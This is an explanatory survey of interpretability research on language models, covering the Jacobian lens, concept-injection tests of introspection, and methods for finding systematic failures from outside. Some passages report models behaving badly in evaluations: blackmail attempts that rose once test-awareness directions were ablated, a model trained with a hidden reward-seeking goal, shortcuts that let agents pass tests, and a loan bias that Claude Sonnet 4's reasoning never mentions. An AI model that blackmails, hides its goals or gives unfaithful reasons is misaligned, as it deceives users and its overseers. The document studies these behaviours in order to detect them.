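The norm function rescales the state, the matrix W turns it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. W is the same matrix the model applies to its final state. Researchers then read the most probable tokens.

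Suppose each state of a lending model has only two numbers, and in the final layer the first raises the score of the word "income" and the second raises the score of "postcode". The logit lens would decode an earlier activation of (2, 1) as "income". But suppose the later layers, on average, turn an activation (a, b) into (0.2a + 0.9b, 0.8a + 0.1b). The Jacobian lens applies this average change, which turns (2, 1) into (1.3, 1.7), and so ranks "postcode" first.

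### Swapping a spider for an ant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens finds it in the middle layers. Each word in the lens corresponds to a direction in the activations. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of each activation unchanged, the model answered "6".

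In 50 questions with a similar hidden step, this kind of swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer directly. This suggests that the model uses the intermediate word to find the answer, and that the swap doesn't work merely because the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8".

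The same swap can also change the answers to different questions. When "France" was replaced with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent instead of France's. In 192 such trials with countries, animals, months and numbers, the swap succeeded 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to calculate the averages. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, he finds the experiments on hidden steps compelling evidence that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, which the lens captures only approximately. The lens may not work on every model, since *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that it failed on a much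 older and smaller one.

### What fails without these representations

The researchers use "J-space" to mean the part of an activation that a few lens directions can account for. To find out what it does, they removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to write next, so that they would disrupt its intermediate steps rather than just block its answer.

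With the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to near zero. It also did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and decoding simple ciphers. But it still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. Its performance on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell below Haiku's, so Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) oversimplifies when it says that the J-space is not involved in recalling simple facts.

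The model's performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately. The written steps seem to replace some of the intermediate results the model would otherwise hold in its J-space. This supports the idea that a chain of thought matters more when a model cannot do all the reasoning internally.

### What the lens misses

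The J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations at any layer. Some of the remaining activity affects the output directly. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the lens during both tasks but affected only the first.

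The lens may therefore show words that have nothing to do with the output and miss things that determine it. In another experiment, the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width and broke them in about the right places, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked about the length of a line. A lending model could likewise apply a well-practised postcode penalty without the word "postcode" appearing in the lens.

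The lens can also name only concepts that correspond to single tokens. It shows "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads) as two separate words, which the reader has to connect. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) offers a way to test for longer phrases. Even with this method, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers cannot make sense of some later ones.

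The lens has still revealed things that the models did not write. When Sonnet 4.5 read a version of the blackmail test, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model began to reply. The researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, and the share of responses in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Nanda cautions that removing the directions may simply stop the model from writing words such as "fake", and that not having written that it is in a test may by itself change how the model acts.

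In the model with the hidden goal, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even at the start of an answer to "What is 17 times 23?", but it showed neither word in a comparison model. Nanda was impressed that the lens could suggest such an unexpected explanation, but he considers the lens more useful for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. Training a model to have an artificial goal may make the goal unusually prominent in its activations, so a goal that arose during ordinary training could be harder to find.

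## Whether models can observe their own internal states

Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens all read a model's activations from outside. Language models also readily describe their own thinking, and asking them would be easier than using these methods. However, a model can give a convincing description without observing its internal states, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1.

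### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counts a model's report about its internal state as introspection only if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the report is true.
- Grounding: the report depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- Internality: the state influences the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written.
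- Metacognitive representation: the model internally represents a fact about its state, instead of just turning the state into words.

A model can describe itself accurately without observing its internal states. Suppose someone asks a lending model whether it penalises a certain postcode, and it correctly answers yes. If it learned this from a newspaper article in its training data, it would still answer yes after engineers removed the penalty. The model could also infer the answer from refusals it wrote earlier in the conversation. That answer does depend on the penalty, but anyone else reading the conversation could make the same inference.

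Lindsey explains the last criterion with a thought experiment. Researchers stimulate a model so that it is more likely to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may write "I am thinking about" because such answers usually begin that way, and then "love" because of the stimulation. The report is true and has the right cause, but the model had not registered anything about its own state before it wrote the word. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments test this criterion only indirectly.

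### Concept injection

Researchers seldom know exactly what a model's activations represent, so they cannot easily check a report about them. Lindsey got around this by adding a known concept to the activations. To find a vector for "bread", he recorded the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for the same prompt with other words. He then added this vector to the model's running state at one layer:

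h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the concept vector and α is the strength of the injection. For example, if h is (2, 1), v is (0.5, −1) and α is 2, the new activation is (3, −1).

The researchers told the model in a prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection and named the injected concept. The report had to come before any mention of the concept, so that the model could not infer the injection from an odd word in its own text.

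Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model Lindsey tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. Injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, the Claude models in public use never reported one. Models usually didn't report weak injections. When the injection was strong, the injected concept dominated the response, as when the "poetry" vector produced "I find poetry as a living breath". Sometimes the model denied an injection that had clearly affected its response. With the "ocean" vector, it wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

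A model's "yes" is more informative than its naming of the concept. Adding a bread vector makes the model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question, but there is no obvious reason it would make "yes" more likely. Injections might still make models agree more in general, so Lindsey repeated them with unrelated questions to which the answer was no. Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. It might also say yes because that lets it mention the injected concept. But when the prompt let it discuss any concept after answering no, it still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials.

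*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on open models with 500 concepts. Google's Gemma 3 27B did best with injections at layer 37 of 62 and strength 4. It reported about 39% of these injections, with no false alarms. The rate ranged by concept from 97% for "trees" to 0% for "monuments".

Before its later training as an assistant, the same model, Gemma, reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The later training mainly stopped these false alarms, both in Gemma and in another model, OLMo. Macar and colleagues traced the change in OLMo to training on pairs of better and worse responses. The researchers also removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, in case its training to deny having thoughts was keeping it from reporting some detections. At a strength of 2, detection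 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's reports therefore depend on how it was trained to talk about itself as well as on what it can detect.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model reads a sentence and has to say what word comes to mind, but the researcher writes its answer for it, such as "bread". When asked whether it meant to say that, the model usually replies that it was an accident. If the researcher injects the bread vector while the model reads the sentence, the model more often claims that it meant to say "bread" and invents a reason. Injecting the vector after the answer does not have this effect, so the model's claim about its intention depends partly on its earlier activations.

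### Testing for privileged access

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares privileged access to the way you feel your own hunger, which other people have to infer. Concept injection tests for this kind of access, because an observer who sees only the prompt cannot know whether an injection took place. Other experiments test for it without altering the model's activations.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict their own behaviour. A typical question gave a model a prompt and asked for the second character of the response it would write. The model had to answer without writing any reasoning first. Training raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on new sets of prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-4o on the same kind of examples about Llama 3.1 70B. Llama predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage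 points, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too, although this training contained no questions about the model itself.

These results suggest that the models used information the training examples did not contain, but they do not show that the models inspected their own states. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out what it would write and then pick out the second character. Similarly, a calculator can "predict" its answer to 17 × 23 by doing the multiplication. The models also did poorly on questions about long responses, such as stories, and the training did not help with related tasks that require self-knowledge.

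GPT-4o may also have done worse simply because it is very different from Llama. A better test compares a model with one that has nearly identical knowledge. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) did this with 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked the models which sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted the similar model's.

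Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to describe what activates particular internal features of Llama 3.1 8B, much as an activation oracle answers questions about activations. The table gives two scores out of 100. The first is a language model's rating of each description against a reference description, and the second measures how well the descriptions of whole activations predicted where the model would respond.

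| Model writing the descriptions | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (a copy of the model described) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after aligning its activations with the smaller model's | 74.1 | 33.8 |

Li and colleagues take the copy's advantage over Qwen and the larger Llama as evidence of privileged access. They found similar patterns when the models predicted the effects of activation patching or of deleting part of the input. But the predecessor, a different model, did as well as the copy, and the larger Llama improved greatly once the researchers translated the activations into a form closer to its own. The advantage seems to come largely from similar internal representations, which related models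 share.

Other comparisons found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama model to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own and each other's behaviour, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models given records of their own past behaviour predicted their later behaviour with a correlation of 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 predicted it from the same records with a correlation of 0.28.

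### Why the definition matters

A model's sampling temperature controls how randomly it picks each token. If token i has the score s_i, the probability of picking it at temperature T is

p_i = exp(s_i ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j exp(s_j ÷ T)

A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks tokens. If two tokens score 2 and 1, the model picks the first 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 62% of the time at a temperature of 2. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) describes a Gemini model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. This counts as introspection under the paper's "lightweight" definition, because the temperature helped cause the report.

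Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a person who learns from a thermometer that she has a fever is not introspecting. They require introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. The four models they tested nearly always reported a high sampling temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it, and no better than chance.

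This is a good argument against the looser definition but weak evidence about introspection in general. Software applies the temperature after the network has calculated its scores, so there may be no internal state for the model to observe.

Some tasks that seem to require a model to access its own activations can be solved from the input alone. In one method, researchers sort sentences into two groups by a property of the model's activations, show the model some examples with their groups, and ask it to sort new sentences. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) trained simple classifiers to do the same task using the representations of the words before the model had processed them. The classifiers matched or outperformed the model. When the researchers derived the groups from randomly shuffled labels, so that the groups no longer matched the sentences' meaning, the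 model did little better than if it had always chosen the larger group.

### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Concept injection avoids that problem, but it is unclear what a successful report refers to. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B reported 31.7%. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of trials at any layer. These figures exclude incoherent responses, which were common with strong injections.

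When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. Partial access to the injected concept should have produced related mistakes, such as "cake" for "bread". Qwen's wrong guesses also came early, about 12 words into the response, while correct names took up to about 43 words. When the injection stopped before the response began, Qwen reported injections about as often, but at the middle and later layers it named the concept much less often.

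Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something has happened, and that the continuing injection then sometimes pushes them to write the right word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a real signal comes with an invented explanation. On this view, correct names are like "love" in Lindsey's thought experiment. The same doubt applies to training that improves naming. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) trained small models to report injections, and Macar and colleagues report that these models named up to 71.2% of concepts not used in training. But if a model learns to write "I detect a thought about", the injection can supply the next word.

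Results differ between models. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injected concepts into models that process both images and text while showing them a plain grey image. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of the injections but named the concept in only 3.3% of trials. The injection made it mention the concept more often, in 8.7% of trials, when it was not asked about its thoughts. Gemma 3 27B named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than when not asked, so at least one model may have some access to the content of the injection.

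Even a "yes" is weaker evidence of detection than it first seemed. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) cites evidence that injections can shift models towards affirmative answers. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this with simple factual questions, but more with questions that resembled the original prompt. With one strong setting, Qwen said in 29% of coherent responses that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was also as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At the other layers, it reported its own injections more often than it agreed with any of these absurd suggestions, so a tendency to agree cannot explain all of its reports.

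### Reporting an injection or reporting something odd

Singh and colleagues argue that the usual test cannot show whether a model detects that someone has altered its activations or only that something is unusual, because both are true in the same trials. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. When the only possible answers were injection and no injection, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injection in these trials, an understandable mistake because neither answer describes what happened. But when the researchers added a third answer for manipulation through the text, Llama did about as well as chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

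Singh and colleagues argue that the reports could come from a process much simpler than introspection, such as a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain size. The rule would be accurate, grounded and internal, but nothing in it would represent the activation as a state of its own. They do not conclude that the models cannot introspect, since a system could monitor its own states without knowing what had caused them. They think that distinguishing introspection from a simpler process will require evidence about the mechanism as well as the answers.

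### The circuits behind the reports

In Gemma 3 27B, Macar and colleagues found "gate features" that make the model answer no by default. An injection activates many features in the layers just after it, and these suppress the gates. Returning the gates to their normal activity during an injection lowered the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' suppressed values into runs with no injection made the model report one in up to 25.1% of trials.

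This process is more complex than pushing the model towards "yes". In 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported both the difference between the two vectors and its exact opposite. A single direction that promotes "yes" could not explain this. But switching off a default "no" when there is enough evidence is still quite close to Singh and colleagues' simple rule.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a harder task. The prompt listed ten words, and the researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the position or answer "none", and only the first token of its answer counted. The text was the same every time, and a general tendency to say yes would not help. Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, three small models were right 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing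 among the ten positions.

Replacing one of the words with the concept's name did not produce the same reports, which suggests that the models were not just picking out an odd word. The researchers traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the separate units of a layer's attention mechanism. One group affected whether the model reported a position, and the other affected which position. When the two groups received activations from injections at different places, the model usually reported the position of the injection used for the second group.

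Zou and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues that detecting an internally caused anomaly is a kind of introspection if it meets Lindsey's criteria, so part of the disagreement is about what "introspection" means. The results are also limited because the researchers used only the 300 concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials. With one set of shuffled labels, Llama wrongly reported a position in 87% of the trials where nothing had been injected.

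In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) question how much it proves when a model correctly locates an injected vector. They injected vectors into one of nine sentences read by OLMo 3 32B and trained a linear classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's activations. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model itself was at chance (11.1%). By the end of training, the model had reached 89.6%. The classifier beat chance even on networks with random weights, reaching 37.2% in one case. An injection evidently leaves a trace that is very easy to find, so a model that learns to report it may not be able to report anything subtler. The model's accuracy also dropped to 37.7% when the researchers injected the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

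### What each side still has to explain

A general alarm for unusual states explains many of these results, but not easily all of them. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections and only 9% of injections in random directions. In Zou and colleagues' task, random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors left the models below chance. If there is an alarm, it responds mainly to changes that correspond to concepts. Sceptics also need to explain why Gemma named concepts more often when asked about its thoughts. Lindsey's "bread" experiment is less of a problem for them, since the earlier injection may simply have made "bread" seem a more likely answer.

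Anyone who interprets these results as introspection still has to show that it extends to states that were not injected. A lending model that penalises a postcode in every application is not in an unusual state when it does so, and a mechanism that detects only unusual states would miss it. Models also report little unless the prompt tells them what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the injected concept. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a state representing pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour and remained detectable where the model formed its answer, and after training the model could name it without error. Without that training, its rate of reports exceeded that in matched control conditions only once, by 2.2 percentage points.

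Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, come closer to the question of whether a model can report its reasons. They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character gave randomly chosen weights to five attributes, such as noise and price, and preferred the option with the highest weighted total:

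value = p1x1 + p2x2 + … + p5x5

The researchers trained the model only on choices, without showing it the weights. They asked it to state the weights in separate conversations, where it had no access to its earlier choices. As in the study of people choosing homes, they compared the stated weights with those they had estimated from its choices. Partway through training, the model already chose well, but the correlation between the two sets of weights was only 0.25. After further training, the correlation rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe the weights.

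In 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate reporter and one inaccurate one, the researchers also measured which parts of the network contributed to the choices and which to the reports. In the accurate reporters, choices and reports both relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate reporters, reports still relied most on layer 38, but choices relied most on layer 49. The contribution patterns for choices and reports had an overall similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. An accurate report thus seems to draw on the same stored information as the decision, which is good evidence of grounding.

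The model may still be recalling a learned fact about Gregor Samsa instead of observing itself make a choice. A recalled fact might be enough for someone who wants to know why an application failed. But most of the smaller Qwen models learned to make the choices without learning to report the weights accurately, and two of them reported weights that tended to be the opposite of those they used.

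## Finding a model's systematic failures from outside

People who can't rely on a model's explanations of itself can still run it on many inputs and collect its mistakes, which requires no access to its activations. But a bank can't use a list of errors alone to predict which of next month's applicants its lending model will misjudge. A failure mode is more useful because it includes a condition, such as "the applicant is self-employed", that the bank can use to predict new errors.

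### How well a condition predicts errors

Suppose a bank knows the right decision for 1,000 past applications, and its model got 100 of them wrong. Two numbers describe how well a condition picks out the errors:

precision = errors that meet the condition ÷ all applications that meet it

recall = errors that meet the condition ÷ all errors

| Condition | Applications that meet it | Errors among them | Precision | Recall |
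|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any applicant | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| Self-employed | 200 | 50 | 25% | 50% |
| Self-employed for under two years | 50 | 30 | 60% | 30% |
| Applicant number 417 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1% |

The first condition covers every error but predicts nothing, and the last is just one entry from the list. The middle two are useful, and the choice between them depends on whether the bank would rather review too many applications or miss more errors. The bank should measure both numbers on applications it did not use to find the condition, because anyone who searches 100 errors for a shared trait will probably find one by chance.

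A condition can also predict errors without causing them. For example, being self-employed might predict a model's errors only because the model misreads irregular income, which is common among the self-employed. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) therefore defines a failure mode as a minimal condition that makes an error more likely. It proposes testing a condition by adding it to problems the model solved and removing it from problems the model got wrong.

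### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from his questioners. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports image classifiers that also got right answers by relying on incidental cues.

Researchers compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other was an older kind of model that uses Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image patches. Both recognised horses well. The researchers then made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model to the pixels. The deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner,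 where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source.

Two edits confirmed that the older model relied on the tag. Cutting it out greatly lowered that model's "horse" score but barely affected the deep network's. Pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse".

The test photographs carried the tags too, so the older model classified them correctly. A list of its errors would not have revealed the problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues instead looked for different ways of being right, using a method they call spectral relevance analysis:

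1. Compute a heat map for every photograph in a category.
2. Group the photographs whose heat maps are similar.
3. Have a person look at each group and judge whether the model is using a sensible clue.

This sorted the older model's horse photographs into four groups. In one group the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the last two, one of upright photographs and one of wide photographs, it relied on the source tag.

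The deep network was also flawed, in that it had learned to use padding as a clue for aeroplanes. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the photographs, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed the flaw when they inspected heat maps from all 20 categories by hand, but the grouping revealed it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

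The method still depends on heat maps, which can misrepresent what a model relied on, and on a person recognising what a group has in common. The evidence that the models used the tag and the padding comes from the edits.

### Slice discovery

Slice discovery starts from a model's errors. A slice is a group of inputs that share some trait, and the aim is to find slices with unusually high error rates. *Domino* (2022) introduced a method for this, which *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) describes in three steps:

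1. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, turns each image into a list of numbers. Images with similar content get similar lists.
2. A statistical model groups the images using these lists, the correct labels and the classifier's predictions. Images in the same group therefore tend to share both their content and the type of mistake.
3. The method returns the groups in which the predictions differ most from the labels.

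Another method, PlaneSpot, ranks groups by error rate multiplied by number of errors. A group of 40 images with 20 errors scores 0.5 × 20 = 10, while a group of 10 images with 8 errors scores 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. The larger group ranks first, although its error rate is lower.

In 1,235 tests where the researchers already knew the slice, Domino found it only 36% of the time, though that was 12 percentage points more often than earlier methods. It gave the slice's exact name in 35% of the tests.

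According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), groups found this way often lack coherence because the lists of numbers mix many properties together. A group of misclassified photographs might share a background, a type of animal and dim lighting, so a person cannot tell which of these matters. Newer methods often tag each image with descriptions first, then compare error rates between tags. *GH-ESD* (2025) proposes possible failures, uses a model that processes images and text to find the image regions they apply to, and tests them statistically. *CB-SLICE* (2026) studies classifiers that must predict named concepts, such as dark skin, before answering, and groups errors by the concepts behind them. This explains the errors more clearly but works only for classifiers built that way.

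These methods can also pick up patterns that arise by chance. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that the standard procedure is to find a slice in one set of data and measure its error rate in another.

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to models that detect toxic comments. An algorithm chooses which errors to show a person, who confirms whether they belong to the same slice. For several slices, this worked well with only 2% to 10% of the available labels. But people had defined the slices in advance, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can find unexpected ones.

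### Searching for new failures in language models

A fixed dataset can reveal only the failures it happens to contain. Since language models accept any text, researchers can also generate new tests as they go. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, do this with a tree search that starts from questions in an existing benchmark. From each question, the search either moves to a new topic or makes small changes to the same question. It decides where to continue with the score

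score = failures ÷ tries + β × √(ln(parent's tries) ÷ tries)

The first term is higher for questions whose variations have often produced failures, and the second is higher for questions the search has tried less. Suppose β is 0.5 and the parent question has 12 tries. A question with 6 failures in 10 tries scores 0.85, and one with 1 failure in 2 tries scores 1.06. The search continues from the second question, although its failure rate is lower, because two tries are too few to judge it by.

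GPT-5.2 writes the new questions and checks the reference answers with web searches and Python code. To find failure modes, the method combines each failed question with a description of the mistake, then groups similar failures and leaves out isolated ones as noise. A language model describes each group using typical failures, failures at the edge of the group, and the most similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. The correct answers help it state where the failure stops.

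The researchers tested 12 models with questions generated from five benchmarks. Between 31% and 90% of the generated questions produced errors. These figures do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the search targets hard questions. The search found 11 groups of failures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 2 from the existing benchmarks, and 19 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 4. Models with more errors also had more groups, which Huang, Jiang and colleagues interpret as more varied weaknesses. But the link may be partly an artefact, because the grouping step has more errors to group for those models.

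For the five models with published figures, 32% to 51% of failures did not fit into any group. Human reviewers found the descriptions coherent and useful, but such descriptions can still fail to predict new errors.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks by which models fail them. If the same models tend to fail a physics question and a coding problem, the two may require a skill those models lack. Saban started with 2,664 tasks and 18 models, and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed. The grouping relied mostly on the pattern of passes and failures and slightly on the tasks' wording. It produced 25 groups, and GPT-5.4 labelled each from five examples.

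Saban then left out one model at a time, rebuilt the groups from the rest, and predicted which groups of tasks the missing model would mostly fail. Saban scored the predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen group that the model mostly fails is ranked above one that it does not. Guessing gives 0.5. Copying the failures of the most similar model scored 0.88, and a majority vote of all the models scored 0.74. This is good evidence that models share patterns of failure. But the predictions do not use GPT-5.4's labels, so the result is not evidence that the labels describe the failures correctly.

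The groups are also poorly separated. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when items are much closer to their own group than to any other, was only 0.12. This was still well above the scores after random shuffling, which averaged −0.085. One group contained 278 tasks, over a fifth of the total, before Saban split it in two.

The underlying scores may be a more serious problem. Saban's totals imply that all four leading models failed 453 of 500 problems from MBPP, a set of mostly basic Python exercises. A scoring error seems more likely than a real weakness of that size. In a separate experiment with 363 conversations, Saban suspected a similar error in a group of 21 tasks that only GPT-5.4 failed.

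### Testing whether a failure recurs

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) take more care over both the tests and the explanations in *ProbeAgent*. They study agents, which are language models that act over many steps with software tools. A candidate test must pass three checks. First, a reference solution must pass the test, and doing nothing must fail it. Second, the scoring code must not rely on hidden or external conditions. Third, a separate reviewer looks for mismatches between the instructions and the scoring. In 1,451 attempts to build a test, the first check rejected 349 candidates and the reviewer rejected another 638. In 565 attempts, the reviewer found a shortcut that would have let an agent pass without doing the intended work.

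When an agent fails a valid test, one method uses a language model to propose a cause. For example, the agent might have calculated a total but stopped before saving the report. The method then builds new tasks that keep the suspected cause and change the rest, perhaps replacing a spreadsheet with a database. If there are at least three new tasks and the same error recurs in at least two-thirds of them, the method counts it as a behaviour of the agent.

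Most proposed causes did not meet this standard. Of the 239, the researchers tested 119 before the budget ran out, and 94 of those had at least three new tasks. Of these 94, 20 met the standard, 26 recurred less often, and 48 did not recur. A plausible explanation of a single failure is therefore a poor predictor of what the agent will do next.

The full study covered 22 combinations of models and agent software and collected 1,244 failures. The method grouped these by cause and produced 536 descriptions. One describes an agent that keeps planning a necessary action without carrying it out. To test the descriptions, the researchers withheld a quarter of the failures. One language model matched these to descriptions, and another judged whether each match involved the same kind of error as the original group. The two agreed 88.5% of the time.

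That figure leaves out failures that matched no description, so it gives little information about recall. A bank also needs to know precision, meaning how often the model fails when the condition holds. The figure doesn't measure this because every withheld case was already a failure. The tests on new tasks measure it more directly. Two people who checked 30 failures accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones.

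The grouping also depends heavily on the requirement that members of a group be more similar to each other than to failures outside it. When Huang, Ma and colleagues removed this requirement in an experiment with 961 failures, the number of groups fell from 505 to 23, and one group contained 650 failures. Agreement on withheld failures dropped from 91.8% to 78.0%. With the requirement, most groups are tiny. The 1,244 failures in the full study formed 565 groups, and the largest had only 15 members.

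### Influences that models do not mention

Many decisions have no answer key. Nobody can say for certain which of two similar candidates deserves an interview, so a search for errors would not detect an unfair preference. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, search for influences on a decision that the model's reasoning does not mention. This resembles the hint test, but with ordinary details of an application in place of planted hints:

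1. OpenAI's o3 reads 30 applications and suggests details that might affect the decision.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application that differ only in one such detail.
3. The model under test decides on both versions.
4. A language model checks whether the reasoning gives the detail as a reason. If it does so in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed, the method drops the detail.
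5. A statistical test checks whether the changed decisions favour one version, with a correction for the number of details tried.

The size of the influence is

effect = (approved only in version A − approved only in version B) ÷ number of pairs

If 80 of 1,000 applicants are approved only in version A and 30 only in version B, the effect is 5 percentage points. If the difference between the versions had no real influence, the changed decisions should split about evenly.

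The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names. The effects were mostly 3 to 5 points. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application was written formally, an effect that earlier manual studies had not covered.

Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions, but its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, its explanation described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other, without mentioning religion in either.

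Grok 4.1 Fast had few unmentioned influences, partly because its reasoning often discussed the applicant's background. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the underlying biases can still exist.

To check the method, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or disfavour certain applicants. The method found 34 of 40 such biases and got the direction of all 34 right. It also correctly dropped all 40 biases that the model was told to state openly. However, these tests used biases that someone had already thought of. The method would detect a consistent postcode penalty in a lending model only if o3 or a person suggested testing postcodes. The rewritten applications may also differ in unintended ways, although another check removed 42% of the proposed details for this or similar reasons.

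### Audits with a planted flaw

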